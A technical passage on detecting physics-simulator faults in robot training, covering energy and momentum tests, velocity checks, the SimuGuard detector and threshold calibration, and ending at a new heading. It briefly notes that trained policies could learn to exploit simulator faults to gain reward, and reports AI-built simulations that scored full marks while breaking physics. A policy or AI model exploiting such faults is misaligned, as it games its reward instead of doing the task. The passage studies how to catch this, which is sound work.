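Libraries differ in what they count as potential energy. In Pinocchio, a robot dynamics library, potential energy is described as that of the gravity field, which leaves out springs. MuJoCo's example model *energy conserving pendulum* has a sliding joint with a spring stiffness of 200 N/m. Stretching that spring by 5 cm stores 0.25 J, and a check based on gravity alone would show this as an unexplained gain in energy when the spring recoils. The model's file also turns on the flag that MuJoCo requires to compute energies.

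For elastic cables with certain stiffness formulas, MuJoCo's reported potential energy can include the energy of stretching the cable even when the cable exerts no tension.

AGX, a commercial physics engine, tracks energy for the bodies and constraints that the user registers. According to Algoryx's *Energy calculations*, it treats all external forces on a rigid body as dissipative, so a push that adds 5 J to a box appears under losses. The total may still balance, but a check that ignores losses would wrongly conclude that the box gained energy without a cause. AGX can separate stored from dissipated energy in stiff constraints only if they start out satisfied, with velocities that don't violate them. An object that begins inside another breaks this condition, making the figures less reliable in episodes that most need checking.

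Damping can also add energy if the user chooses bad coefficients. MuJoCo lets the damping force follow a polynomial in velocity, $-(av + bv|v| + cv^3)$, and doesn't check that the result always opposes the motion. With $a = 1$, $b = -3$ and $c = 1$, the force at $v = 1$ is $+1$, so the damper pushes the joint forward. A negative damping loss in the recording reveals this mistake.

Timing errors are harder to notice. According to MuJoCo's documentation, contacts, Jacobians and passive forces read before a step are one step out of date. Body positions can also lag behind joint angles. If an object falls at 2 m/s and the step is 2 ms, a height that is one step old is wrong by 4 mm, an error of 0.04 J per kilogram in potential energy. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael found a much smaller mismatch in Reacher, a benchmark with a two-link arm, where the observation combined updated joint angles with fingertip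 positions from an earlier stage of the step. Calling `mj_forward` after the step recomputed the positions and reduced the error from about $6 \times 10^{-9}$ to the limit of numerical precision. The extra call takes computing time, so it may be better to store the raw state during training and compute the energies later for a sample of episodes.

### The passive-energy test

Friction and impact losses are the hardest terms to compute accurately. A weaker test avoids them by using the fact that losses can only reduce energy. For a group of objects without motors, the test is

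$$E(t) \le E(t_0) + W_{\text{in}} + \varepsilon,$$

where $E$ is the group's kinetic plus potential energy, $W_{\text{in}}$ is the work that the robot and other outside forces have done on the group since time $t_0$, and $\varepsilon$ allows for numerical error. If nothing outside the group supplies work, the test needs only masses, positions and velocities.

The group should include every passive object that can pass energy to another. A resting ball gains energy when a rolling ball hits it, so a test of that ball alone would raise a false alarm. For the can ejected in evaluation, the group is the can and the basket. The can weighs 10 g, so its jump from 0.2 to 22 m/s in one 4 ms step added

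$$\Delta K = \tfrac12 \times 0.01 \times (22^2 - 0.2^2) \approx 2.4\ \text{J}.$$

Gravity could have supplied only about 0.08 mJ of the can's energy gain during the step. The gain corresponds to a power of about 600 W, and no robot link was touching the can. The basket was at rest, so it could not have supplied the energy either.

The contact impulse gives the same figure. When an impulse $P$ acts at a contact whose velocity changes from $u_0$ to $u_1$, it does work $\tfrac12 P \cdot (u_0 + u_1)$. If the can's motion stays on one line, the impulse is about 0.22 N·s and the average velocity about 11 m/s, which gives 2.4 J. This form helps when the check must identify the contact responsible. Zhou and colleagues' detector uses neither calculation. It compares speeds, and human reviewers make the final judgement.

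Testing the whole scene at once would be less sensitive. An arm that lifts 5 kg by half a metre does about 25 J of work against gravity, and much of that energy is lost when the arm comes down. Over an episode, losses of this size could hide the can's 2.4 J. A small object therefore needs its own energy check, ideally over both single steps and longer periods. For example, an unrecorded torque of 0.05 N·m driving a joint at 2 rad/s adds only 0.4 mJ in a 4 ms step but 1 J in ten seconds, so only a running total would reveal it.

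Haptics engineers, who build motorised handles that let people feel virtual objects, have long used such a running total. Blake Hannaford and Jee-Hwan Ryu's version, the passivity observer, multiplies force by velocity at the handle at every time step and adds up the results. If the total shows that a virtual wall has returned more energy than the user put in, the simulation is creating energy. The same sum works for contacts between a simulated object and its surroundings.

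### A Newton's cradle that gained energy

The test can work without velocities. Kinetic energy is never negative, so if the potential energy alone exceeds the total energy available earlier, the objects must have gained energy. *PhysCodeGym* (Shao, He and colleagues, 2026) used this test to catch a faulty Newton's cradle. In that benchmark, AI coding agents recreate a video as a physical simulation in the 3D program Blender, so the example involves no trained robot policy.

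GPT-6-Astra, an OpenAI model, made the cradle. A gripper released the ball and had cleared the cradle by frame 85 of 240. From then on the supports were fixed and nothing could legitimately add energy. Shao and colleagues estimated the total energy by fitting the free swing before the first impact. The largest of their four estimates was about 4.97 mJ. At frame 236, about five seconds after the release, the gravitational potential energy alone was 9.44 mJ. The cradle had therefore gained at least 4.47 mJ, or 90% of its original energy. Any remaining motion at that moment would make the gain larger.

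The recreation had earned full marks for showing the right objects and events, so neither score revealed the fault. The measurement is convincing partly because it avoids velocities near the impacts. At 30 frames per second, a ball can arrive, collide and leave between two frames, so the change in its position is a poor guide to its speed. The top of a swing is a better place to measure, because the kinetic energy is close to zero there and height accounts for nearly all the energy.

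### Momentum in flight

When a robot or object touches nothing, gravity is normally the only external force on it. Its centre of mass must then accelerate at $g$, and its angular momentum about the centre of mass must stay constant. With $x_c$ for the position of the centre of mass and $L$ for the angular momentum, the residuals over one step are

$$e_p = \left\|\Delta \dot x_c - g h\right\|, \qquad e_L = \left\|\Delta L\right\|.$$

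For a robot with several links, the angular momentum is

$$L = \sum_i \left[m_i\,(x_i - x_c) \times (\dot x_i - \dot x_c) + I_i\,\omega_i\right],$$

where $m_i$, $x_i$, $I_i$ and $\omega_i$ are the mass, position, inertia and angular velocity of link $i$, all expressed in a fixed frame.

Neither formula includes the motors, because a motor applies equal and opposite torques to two links, and these cancel in the total momentum. Damping inside the joints cancels in the same way. The tests are therefore useful for jumping and running robots, whose motor work is tedious to record. A robot can still turn its body in the air by swinging its legs, so the check should test $L$ rather than the body's orientation.

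Flight here means that no contact with anything outside the robot carries a force, even if the robot's own links touch each other. If the residual is large during flight, either the contact report has missed a contact or some other force is acting. That force may be deliberate, since training code often pushes legged robots at random to make their policies more robust. Some engines also slow bodies down artificially. AGX, for example, counts the energy lost to linear and angular velocity damping. The check should subtract such forces if the recording contains them and otherwise skip the affected steps.

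PhysCodeGym describes a simulation that clearly fails the centre-of-mass test. GPT-6-Astra had recreated a billiard scene in which the cue ball stayed on the table and passed the ordinary physical checks. Shao and colleagues reran the scene with the ball sent outwards. From frame 117, the whole ball was beyond the table's edge, but it stayed at the same height until the end, about four seconds later. When they limited the support to the actual tabletop, the ball fell with an acceleration of 9.81 m/s². The passive-energy test would not have caught the original fault, because a ball that floats at a constant height without speeding up gains no energy.

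A robust check needs to test both energy and momentum, because momentum tests miss some errors that energy tests catch. When an engine pushes two overlapping links of the same robot apart, the forces on them are equal and opposite. The total momentum stays the same even if the links fly apart violently, so only an energy test would catch the error. The can's ejection would also pass the flight test, because the push happened during a contact and the can then fell as any thrown object would.

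### The error floor set by the integrator

A correct simulation also leaves a residual, because the engine advances time in steps. DART's *Numerical Methods Primer* describes a common scheme, semi-implicit Euler, in which the engine first updates the velocities, then solves the constraints, and finally moves the bodies at their new velocities. For an object of mass $m$ in free fall, this means

$$v' = v - gh, \qquad z' = z + hv'.$$

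Substituting these values into the kinetic and potential energy gives a change of

$$\Delta E = -\tfrac12 m g^2 h^2$$

in every step, whether the object is rising or falling. At 4 ms, a 1 kg object loses about 0.8 mJ per step, or 0.19 J in one second. That is 0.4% of the 48 J of kinetic energy it would gain by falling from rest for that second. The error is small and always a loss, so it won't trigger the passive-energy test. Forward Euler, which moves the object at its old velocity, produces a gain of the same size. This fits the description in ArtiSynth's *Mechanical Models II* of the symplectic (semi-implicit) scheme as the more energy-conserving of the two.

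The centre-of-mass test has a much lower error floor in this example. The velocity changes by exactly $-gh$ each step, so $e_p$ is zero apart from rounding. For a robot with several links, a small error remains because the engine updates joint velocities instead of total momentum. This error shrinks as the step size decreases.

If the time steps are too long, numerical error can make energy useless as a test. Gymnasium, a widely used library of reinforcement-learning environments, sets Acrobot's time step to 0.2 s by default. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael measured how far Acrobot's energy drifted without a trained policy, in simulator runs that used a fourth-order Runge-Kutta integrator (RK4), which is normally very accurate. They also changed the mass of one link or the length of another, and tested whether they could detect the change using the energy formula for the unmodified robot.

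| Step size | Relative energy drift | Smallest detectable change in a link's mass or length |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s, as shipped | 0.36% | None found, even at 30% |
| 0.05 s | 0.0004% | 0.1% or less |
| 0.01 s | 0.0000015% | 0.1% or less |

A separate measurement over 40 seconds without motor torque gave a lower drift of 0.065% at the released step of 0.2 s, so the drift depends on which runs are measured. The conclusion was the same in both cases. At this step, a search for a conserved quantity still returned one candidate, but 62% of it was unrelated to the energy. Recovering the energy required simulating Acrobot with shorter steps than the released version uses.

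Robot simulators usually use time steps of 2 to 4 ms, so their error floor is often lower than Acrobot's. But many use first-order integrators, whose errors shrink more slowly than RK4's as the step gets shorter. The choice of integrator also determines whether a correctly simulated object appears to gain or lose energy, as MuJoCo's documentation shows.

| MuJoCo integrator | Documented effect on energy |
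|---|---|
| `Euler` | Fast-spinning objects with uneven inertia can gain energy and diverge |
| `implicitfast` | A free spinning object never gains kinetic energy, and tumbling slowly loses it; a complicated pendulum diverges |
| `implicit` | The same pendulum loses energy |
| `RK4` | The same pendulum conserves energy well |
| `discrete`, new in September 2026 | Stiff springs and contacts lose extra energy |

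With `implicitfast`, the energy loss from tumbling grows with the square of both the spin rate and the step size, so an object that spins twice as fast loses about four times as large a share of its energy per step. With `Euler`, a spinning object may gain energy even when its contacts are simulated correctly. A designer can measure this baseline error by running the same scene with the motors off and the objects moving freely at the speeds and spin rates expected in training.

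### Impacts, springs and moving platforms

A bouncing ball can fail a step-by-step energy test even when the simulation is correct. In an engine with soft contacts, the contact's virtual spring stores part of the ball's energy as the ball presses into the floor. The spring returns some of this energy over several steps, so the ball's kinetic energy rises with no apparent source. MuJoCo's documentation notes that a soft contact can push while the bodies are already separating, so its power is briefly positive. The check should therefore compare the energy before the first touch with the energy after separation. For objects that stay in contact, it can add an allowance for the energy stored in the virtual spring. A 1 kg block resting 0.4 mm deep stores about 2 mJ, which is negligible for most robots but a large share of the cradle's 4.97 mJ.

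Energy checks also need some tolerance for friction. Under the textbook rule, friction removes as much energy as possible from a sliding contact, but MuJoCo's friction forces may remove less. A check that predicts the loss from the friction coefficient and the sliding speed will therefore find discrepancies in correct episodes. A safer check requires only that friction doesn't add energy, measured relative to the surface it acts on.

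Some collision rules create energy. A common rule sets the speed at which two bodies separate to a fixed fraction of the speed at which they approached. Without friction, this rule never adds energy. With friction, an off-centre hit also spins the body, which changes the approach speed at the point of contact during the collision. The rule may then give a larger push than a real material could return, and a long or jointed body can leave the collision with more energy than it had. This motion is impossible even though the engine has applied its rule correctly. Summing $\tfrac12 P \cdot (u_0 + u_1)$ over the contacts of an impact shows whether the impact added energy.

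Energy stored before the recording starts causes similar confusion. A compressed spring in a gripper can legitimately throw an object, so its energy belongs in $E(t_0)$. Objects that overlap in the initial scene also store energy like a compressed spring, but unintentionally. In the LIBERO scenes with objects placed inside the floor or table, Zhou and colleagues measured object speeds of up to 1.83 m/s as MuJoCo pushed the objects out, which is about 1.7 J of kinetic energy per kilogram. As with penetration depth, the check should start once the objects have settled, because a baseline that includes this brief peak can hide a smaller fault later.

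Moving platforms can add energy to objects even though the robot's model has no motor for them. A lift that raises a 1 kg box by half a metre gives it 4.9 J. A conveyor belt is less obvious because some of its work is lost to friction. If it brings a 1 kg parcel from rest to the belt's speed of 1 m/s, it does 1 J of work, half of which becomes the parcel's kinetic energy and half heat from sliding. In both cases, the check has to compute the work by integrating over time the force on the object times the platform's velocity at the contact.

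Engineers who simulate structures and materials already account for this. *Statement of energy balance*, a page from the manual of the simulation program Abaqus, counts motion prescribed by the user as external work and has separate terms for the work of the artificial forces that enforce contacts and other constraints. The total normally stays constant to within 1%. A robotics check can separate these terms in the same way, which would show the can's 2.4 J as work done by the contact solver instead of combining it with other terms in a general balance.

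Bodies driven by motion capture need the same treatment. In MuJoCo, the calling program sets a mocap body's pose directly at each step. Some manipulation tasks move the gripper by attaching it to such a body with a constraint. The recording has no joint velocity for the mocap body, so the check must compute its velocity from successive poses. The body's strength is also unlimited, so a policy that controls it can put far more energy into an object than the real arm could. The energy balance closes once the check counts the work done by the attachment, but the designer should then compare the attachment's power with the arm's rated power.

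Code that changes the state between steps can add energy without exerting any force. Zhou and colleagues found that a fixture in RoboCasa sets its own door joint this way. If this shifts the door or starts it moving, no recorded force explains the change. A recorder can compute the energy just before and after each such change to the state and count the difference as external work.

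## Detecting impossible speeds and sudden velocity changes

Velocity checks take less work than energy checks because they need only the positions and velocities that the recorder already stores, not masses or forces. Three separate tests are useful. They check whether a speed exceeds what the hardware allows, whether a velocity changes by more than a plausible force could cause in one physics step, and whether a body ends up somewhere its recorded velocity could not have taken it.

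### Speeds above a hardware limit

The manufacturer usually publishes speed limits for the robot's own joints. Franka Robotics' *Control Interface Specification and Robot Limits* sets maximum commanded joint speeds of 2.62 to 5.26 rad/s for the FR3, a research arm with seven joints, and a maximum hand speed of 3.0 m/s. A command beyond these limits stops the real arm with an error, so a policy that relies on faster motion will fail on hardware even if the simulated physics is otherwise correct.

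One number per joint is too lenient near the end of the joint's range, where the arm needs room to brake. For a joint at angle $q$ that is moving towards its upper end $q_{\max}$, Franka's limit is

$$\dot q_{\lim}(q) = \min\left(\dot q_{\text{nom}},\; \max\left(0,\; \sqrt{2\,\ddot q_{\text{dec}}\,(q_{\max}-q)} - \dot q_{\text{off}}\right)\right),$$

where $\dot q_{\text{nom}}$ is the nominal limit, $\ddot q_{\text{dec}}$ a braking rate and $\dot q_{\text{off}}$ a safety offset. The base joint has a braking rate of 6 rad/s² and an offset of 0.66 rad/s. At 0.1 rad from its end it may move at only 0.44 rad/s, a sixth of the nominal 2.62.

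These limits apply to commands, and Franka Robotics notes that they may be stricter than the hardware requires. A knock can also push a real joint past them. An overspeed in simulation is therefore worth flagging, because the real arm would probably have rejected the motion, but it doesn't prove that the motion was physically impossible.

Isaac Lab's joint-speed termination condition, `joint_vel_out_of_limit`, runs once per control step, so it can miss a joint that exceeds the limit for only one physics step (*Source code for isaaclab.envs.mdp.terminations*).

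Loose objects have no data sheet that gives a maximum speed. An object that falls 46 cm reaches 3 m/s, the top speed of the FR3's hand, even when the physics engine works correctly. When Zhou and colleagues applied a limit of 1 m/s to objects in 4,800 RoboLab evaluation episodes, it flagged 43.1% of the episodes, and only about a tenth of the flags marked real faults.

### Velocity changes too large for one physics step

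A sudden change is more informative than a high speed, because ordinary forces need time to act. The test is

$$\|v_{t+1} - v_t\| > a_{\lim}\, h,$$

where $h$ is the length of the physics step and $a_{\lim}$ the largest acceleration the designer will accept. In 4 ms, gravity changes a velocity by 0.04 m/s. The FR3's hand, at its highest commanded acceleration of 9 m/s², also changes speed by about 0.04 m/s. Ordinary impacts are more abrupt: a mug that the robot sets down at 0.3 m/s may stop within one step. The limit has to lie above such impacts, and it helps to require that the object is moving fast after the change, since an impact with a table mostly slows things down.

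Ejections usually exceed these values by a wide margin. The median false overlap between can and basket was 21.5 mm. If that is removed in one 4 ms step, the earlier formula of depth divided by time gives about 5.4 m/s. Zhou and colleagues measured a velocity change of 4.36 m/s, so the formula is fairly good for the typical case but poor for individual ones. The can that reached 22 m/s had a reported overlap of 27.5 mm, for which the formula predicts only 6.9 m/s. In the stress test with the can and basket, PhysX with RoboTwin's settings gave a median exit speed of 0.13 m/s for overlaps below 10 mm and 9.4 m/s for deeper ones, a much sharper rise than the formula implies. The formula is probably most useful in reverse, to estimate the overlap behind a velocity jump. A jump of 5 m/s in a 4 ms step suggests an overlap of roughly 20 mm, which the engineer can look for in the contact report.

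A cap on the depenetration velocity doesn't reliably limit an object's speed. In an evaluation episode on RoboDojo, a test tube left its rack at 4.31 m/s although its cap was 3 m/s. It left at 1.88 m/s with a cap of 1 m/s, and at 0.62 m/s with a cap of 0.3 m/s.

### Why the test has to run at every physics step

Zhou and colleagues plotted the can's speed around the first ejection in 37 evaluation episodes. The median speed was 0.15 m/s one step before the ejection. The largest one-step rise in speed came at the step where the ejection began in 33 episodes, and within four steps of it in the other four. The median of these rises was 5.7 m/s. A camera running at 30 frames per second takes a picture about every eight of these steps.

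If a check reads velocities only once per control step, which lasts 40 ms on RoboDojo, gravity alone changes a falling object's velocity by 0.39 m/s between readings. A limit of 0.35 m/s on that change, which is safe at 4 ms, would flag every dropped object. Raising the limit tenfold to 3.5 m/s avoids this but misses slower ejections, such as the mug that left the gripper at 1.57 m/s in a failed LIBERO episode.

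Some events also end before the next logged reading. In another LIBERO evaluation episode, a finger touched a ketchup bottle again during release, and the bottle's speed rose from 0.25 to 0.62 m/s for a single 2 ms step. The extra speed moved the bottle by about 0.7 mm, and the episode still succeeded. A LIBERO control step spans 25 physics steps, so a log recorded once per control step could easily show nothing unusual in either position or velocity.

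The check can run at every step without storing the whole trajectory, by keeping each body's previous velocity and updating two numbers per episode: the highest speed and the largest change in velocity so far. This adds little enough overhead to use during training, when recording every step often adds too much.

### Motion that doesn't match its own positions

Both velocity tests trust the recorded velocity. A body that jumps 30 cm in one 2 ms step has in effect moved at 150 m/s, but if something wrote the new position directly, the recorded velocity may be zero. For a free object, the position residual is

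$$e_x = \left\|x_{t+1} - x_t - h\,v_{t+1}\right\|.$$

With the semi-implicit scheme described earlier, $e_x$ is zero apart from rounding, because the engine moves the object at its new velocity. Using the old velocity $v_t$ by mistake would produce a residual of 87 mm for the can's launch, even though the engine's positions and velocities are consistent. The check needs a small tolerance for integrators that combine several velocities within a step.

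The position and velocity must also be measured at the same point on the body. Zhou and colleagues record the velocity of each body's centre of mass, while many engines output the position of a reference frame elsewhere on the body. If the two points are 5 cm apart and the body spins at 10 rad/s, their velocities can differ by 0.5 m/s, which produces a false residual of 2 mm over a 4 ms step.

A large residual usually means that benchmark code moved the object between steps, the engine reset the scene after an invalid state, or the solver separated overlapping bodies by shifting their positions without changing their velocities. A speed test does not detect this last kind of shift. In each case, the check should record the jump and whether any code wrote to the state at that moment, to distinguish deliberate resets, which are harmless, from unexplained jumps.

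The earlier test of whether a contact's depth grew faster than the bodies moved uses positions in a similar way. It also helps decide which flags deserve attention. In Zhou and colleagues' review of RoboDojo evaluation episodes, 15 of the 18 checked flags that failed this test were real artifacts, compared with about 30% of all flags on that benchmark.

### A detector that combines speed, contact and distance

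SimuGuard, the auditing tool that Zhou and colleagues built for their evaluations, uses velocity tests in its first stage but adds conditions about contact and distance. An object becomes a candidate when all of these hold:

- It touched another body within the last 40 ms.
- It moves faster than 0.5 m/s.
- Its velocity changed by at least 0.35 m/s within one 4 ms step.

The stage then confirms the candidate if, within 240 ms, the object travels at least 4 cm and either flies free for at least 16 ms or stays in violent contact with its container (with a velocity change of at least 0.75 m/s and a speed of at least 1.0 m/s). Later stages discard motion that gravity or a body pushed by the robot can explain.

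The velocity limit corresponds to an acceleration of 87.5 m/s², about nine times gravity. It scales with the physics step, so on LIBERO's 2 ms steps it becomes 0.175 m/s. The distance condition excludes objects that rattle in place, since these can have large velocity changes. The alternative to free flight matters for stacked bowls and similar objects, which may bounce around inside a container without leaving it.

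A gentle push can stay below the limit on velocity change per step. If a soft contact accelerates an object evenly to 1 m/s over 20 ms, its velocity changes by only 0.1 m/s in each 2 ms step. This may partly explain why SimuGuard found so few ejections on MuJoCo, although MuJoCo's default contacts also throw objects less far. A second test over a window of 20 to 40 ms would catch such cases, but it would have to account for gravity more carefully. The stage also tracks only objects, not robot links, so a training check needs separate tests for the robot's joints.

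Zhou and colleagues compared the full detector with three simpler rules on the 4,800 RoboLab evaluation episodes. They set every rule to flag 15.9% of episodes and estimated precision and recall from 200 episodes that one of the researchers had watched.

| Rule | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| SimuGuard | 26% | 84% |
| Highest speed | 20% | 65% |
| Largest velocity change in one step | 19% | 62% |
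| Largest penetration depth | 13% | 34% |

The combination clearly helps, but a plain speed rule does surprisingly well. With its limit tuned on the reviewed episodes, the rule reached an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 41, compared with 39 for SimuGuard. This tuning gave the speed rule an advantage, because Zhou and colleagues had fixed SimuGuard's thresholds before the run. Even so, a designer with a few hundred labelled episodes from their own task could reasonably start with the speed rule.

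### Filtering reference motions by joint speed

Velocity limits can also screen data before any policy trains on it. Guan, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *LIMMT*, trained policies for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, to imitate motion captured from people. They replayed each reference motion in a simulator and discarded clips shorter than half a second, as well as clips whose joint speeds exceeded the robot's limits by more than 0.05 rad/s. The remaining clips received a score of

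$$S = 100 - \sum_i w_i L_i,$$

where the six penalties $L_i$ measure floating, ground penetration, excess joint speed, foot sliding, self-collision and jerk, which is the rate of change of acceleration. Clips with a score of at least 90 stayed in the training set.

Excess joint speed has little influence on this score. Clips with more than 0.05 rad/s of excess are discarded, and the weight is 44.22 per rad/s, so the remaining clips lose at most about 2.2 points. Floating has a weight of 24.19, so a clip in which the robot floats for 41% of the frames loses the full 10 points.

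Guan and colleagues chose the low weight based on an experiment in which they removed the worst tenth of the clips by each measure in turn and trained a policy on the rest. On their scale of impact on the policy, removing floating clips scored +2.6, while removing clips with excess joint speed scored −2.8. Fast motions were apparently worth keeping even when they slightly exceeded the robot's limits. But a policy can learn from a reference motion without matching it exactly, so the result doesn't show that a check should tolerate excess speed in the motion a simulated robot actually performs.

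Penalties add up, so three moderate faults at 4 points each are enough to reject a clip. Guan and colleagues' claim that any clip below 90 must contain at least one severe violation therefore doesn't follow from the formula. The physical filter as a whole raised the success rate of one tracking system, Any2Track, from 94.2% to 95.4%, which is about one standard deviation across ten training runs. Nobody has measured how much of this gain came from the joint-speed cut.

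### Spikes in acceleration

A fixed limit requires some knowledge of the task. Prabhudesai, Satpathy and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Physics Olympiad via Reinforcement Learning on Physics Simulators*, avoided this by comparing each body's acceleration with its own recent values. They used MuJoCo to generate physics questions for training language models, so their scenes contain no robot policy. Sometimes a block hit a pulley or slid off a plane, which the question didn't mention and which made the recorded answer misleading. Their program computes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the acceleration in a sliding window, and cuts the trace at the start of the window if

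$$\max_i |a_i - \mu| \ge 5\sigma.$$

The rule keeps the part of the trajectory before the cut. Most of the events it removes are legitimate collisions, so it detects sudden motion whether or not that motion is physically possible.

The window includes the spike itself, and this limits what the rule can detect. A large spike raises $\sigma$ along with the deviation. If $m$ of the $n$ samples in the window share one extreme value and all the others are equal, the ratio of deviation to $\sigma$ is

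$$\sqrt{\frac{n-m}{m}},$$

however large the spike is. A spike of one step can reach the limit of 5 only if the window has at least 26 samples, and a push that lasts $m$ steps needs at least $26m$. PhysX typically ejects an object in one step, which would require about 0.1 seconds of data at 4 ms per step. In the stress test, MuJoCo's default contacts took a median of 38.6 ms to clear an overlap, or about 19 steps of 2 ms. If the acceleration were constant during that time, the window would have to cover about one second.

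The rule also misses faults that last. An object that vibrates throughout the window raises $\sigma$ so much that a real ejection may not stand out. A peg that slides slowly through a wall has almost no acceleration. Conversely, a body at rest has a $\sigma$ near zero, so a harmless nudge can trigger the rule. As Prabhudesai and colleagues write the condition, perfectly constant acceleration also meets it, because both sides of the inequality are then zero and the condition accepts equality.

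A training check is safer if it computes $\mu$ and $\sigma$ only from samples before the one being tested and requires a minimum change in m/s². It should also apply an absolute velocity limit, because vibration can't raise that limit.

### Objects that move too smoothly

All of these tests look for motion that is too fast or too abrupt, so they can miss implausible motion that is slow and smooth. In RoboLab evaluations, a plate rose 10 cm with one finger of a fully open gripper, and a drill hung from a finger beyond the edge of the table. Such an object moves at the speed of the hand. If the hand rises 10 cm in two seconds, the object moves at 0.05 m/s, a tenth of SimuGuard's minimum speed.

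Zhou and colleagues' rule for stuck objects, described earlier in the discussion of friction, flags an object if it still moves with the fingers half a second after the gripper opens and has no other support. By then, an unsupported object should have fallen 1.2 m or landed on something. SimuGuard's ejection test had flagged only 45 of the 179 episodes that this rule found.

Zhou and colleagues checked 20 clips and found that 10 were false alarms, 5 of them from bin-packing tasks. If the 20 clips are typical, between about 50 and 130 of the 179 episodes could plausibly be faulty. The rule's recall is unknown. Zhou and colleagues wrote the rule after their review found a remote control stuck to an open gripper, which the ejection test had missed, so catching that episode isn't independent evidence of the rule's recall.

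A finger can legitimately carry an object by its handle or under its rim, so a designer may want the rule to check the direction of the contact force too. A finger that presses only on the vertical side of a free object should push it away, since nothing presses back from the other side. This check would matter most in lifting tasks, where a reward for height would reinforce raising an object the policy had never grasped. Only 5 of the 179 flagged evaluation episodes counted as successes, but those policies were no longer learning, so they had no chance to learn to exploit the fault.

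## Choosing thresholds

A measurement becomes a check only when it has a limit, and the choice of limit can matter as much as the choice of measurement. A workable procedure has four steps:

1. Derive a rough scale for the quantity from the engine's settings or the robot's hardware.
2. Measure the same quantity, with the same code, on episodes known to be sound.
3. Set the limit from the upper tail of those measurements, according to how many false alarms the training run can afford.
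4. Rescale the limit when the physics step changes, and measure again.

### Starting from a physical scale

A designer can use the scale to estimate where ordinary motion ends and faults begin. In Zhou and colleagues' stress test, PhysX began to throw the can at overlaps of about 10 mm, so a depth limit meant to catch ejections should be close to that. A scene may also need a second limit to detect a peg penetrating the wall of a hole with 0.5 mm of clearance. That limit has to be a fraction of a millimetre, but larger than the overlap between objects at rest.

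Dividing a measurement by its scale often makes a single limit work across many scenes. Zhou and colleagues ran 13 standard contact tests, without a robot, in each of three physics engines. Only gravity could speed the objects up, so they divided each object's speed by the speed of a free fall from the highest starting point in the scene. The largest ratio was between 0.95 and 1.00 in 38 of the 39 runs. It was 4.73 in the other run, where PhysX threw a light cube out from under a heavy one. Their limit of 1.5 separates this run from the rest. Speed alone separates them much less clearly, because the thrown cube reached 63 m/s, while objects in sound runs reached 48 m/s after sliding off their supports and continuing to fall.

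### How false alarms add up

A limit that looks strict for one physics step can be lax for a whole episode. Suppose sound motion exceeds the limit in one step out of 100,000. In an episode of 4,000 steps, or 16 seconds at 4 ms per step, the probability of at least one false alarm is

$$1-(1-10^{-5})^{4000} \approx 3.9\%$$

if the steps are independent. With 4,096 parallel episodes, the check flags about 160 sound ones in every batch.

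In practice, steps are rarely independent. A rattling object may exceed the limit several times in a row, and if false alarms come in runs of ten steps, they affect only about 0.4% of episodes. Dependence between steps can't raise the share of affected episodes above 4%, the sum of the per-step probabilities, which is only slightly more than the 3.9% for independent steps. Adding tests can raise it much further. Two tests on each of five objects, all with the same false-alarm rate per step, give a false alarm in about 33% of episodes if the tests are independent.

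Rare faults make the problem harder. If a share $q$ of episodes contains a real fault, the check's recall is $r$, and it flags a share $f$ of the sound episodes, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{q\,r}{q\,r + (1-q)\,f}.$$

If $q$ is 1%, $f$ is 3.9% and $r$ is 84%, which is SimuGuard's estimated recall on RoboLab evaluation episodes, precision is about 18%. In the batch of 4,096, the check catches 34 of 41 real cases and raises 159 false alarms. For half the flags to be real, $f$ would have to fall to 0.85%, or about two false alarms per million steps.

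Precision also changes as the policy learns. If the policy discovers a fault that increases its reward, and 10% of episodes eventually contain that fault, the same limit has a precision of about 70%. Precision measured early in training is therefore a poor estimate of precision in later batches.

### Setting the limit from whole episodes

Calibrating on the highest value in each episode avoids having to know how the steps depend on one another. The designer records this maximum for $n$ trusted episodes, sorts the values and takes the $k$-th smallest as the limit, with

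$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil,$$

where $\alpha$ is the acceptable share of sound episodes that the check flags. A new sound episode exceeds this limit with probability at most $\alpha$, provided it is exchangeable with the trusted ones, meaning that their order carries no information.

This method is a form of conformal prediction, which robotics researchers already use to detect failures. Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, applied it to two-armed robots, using scores from a learned model of normal behaviour instead of physical quantities. They note that only whole trajectories have to be exchangeable, so the time steps within each one can be correlated. They also smooth each sequence of scores over 50 samples before taking the maximum. A physics check shouldn't do this, because it would hide an ejection that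 lasts one step.

The "+1" in the formula matters for small samples. With 100 trusted episodes and $\alpha$ at 1%, the formula selects the largest value, and the expected false-alarm rate is 0.99%. Taking the 99th of the 100 values instead doubles the rate to 1.98%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), a failure detector for robots, uses an uncorrected quantile, so it describes its error rate as approximate. With fewer than 99 episodes, $k$ is larger than $n$, so the method can't support a 1% rate.

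Even the corrected rate is an average over all the reference sets the designer might have collected. If the limit is the largest value from 100 episodes, there is a 1 in 20 chance that its true false-alarm rate is about 3% or more. The designer needs 299 episodes to be 95% confident that the rate is within 1%. *Finite sample guarantees for quantile estimation* (2021) treats this problem for detectors in control systems. The aim there is to find the smallest limit that meets the accepted rate, since an enormous limit would also meet it but would detect very little.

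How large $\alpha$ should be depends on the consequences of a flag. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) sets one limit per task, at the 0.9 quantile of the maxima, so about one sound run in ten raises an alarm. That may be acceptable for a robot that can stop and ask for help, but in a batch of 4,096 runs it would mean about 400 false alarms. Separate limits per task are still a good idea because tasks differ in object weight and motion speed.

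The threshold can also be based on the number of flags that people can review. *Setting the threshold for high throughput detectors* (2017) does this for fast data streams such as network traffic. If an engineer can review 20 flags per batch of 4,096, $\alpha$ should be about 0.5%. The same paper points out that a higher alert rate than expected shows that the reference model no longer fits the data. In training, a rise from 0.5% to 5% could mean that the policy has found a fault, or only that it has learned a faster way to do the task, so someone should look at the flagged episodes.

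When a check combines several tests, the rule for combining them determines the false-alarm rate. The method in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras et al., 2025) raises an alarm only when two indicators both exceed their limits, so false alarms are no more common than with either indicator alone. If one test is enough to flag an episode, the rates can add up, so the designer has to divide $\alpha$ among the tests. Requiring agreement would be a poor choice for penetration depth and speed, because the check would miss a peg that sinks into a wall without exceeding the speed limit.

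Römer and colleagues also let the limits vary with time, following the average score of successful runs. Time-varying limits seem less suitable for reinforcement learning, where the time of first contact changes as the policy improves.

### Which episodes to trust

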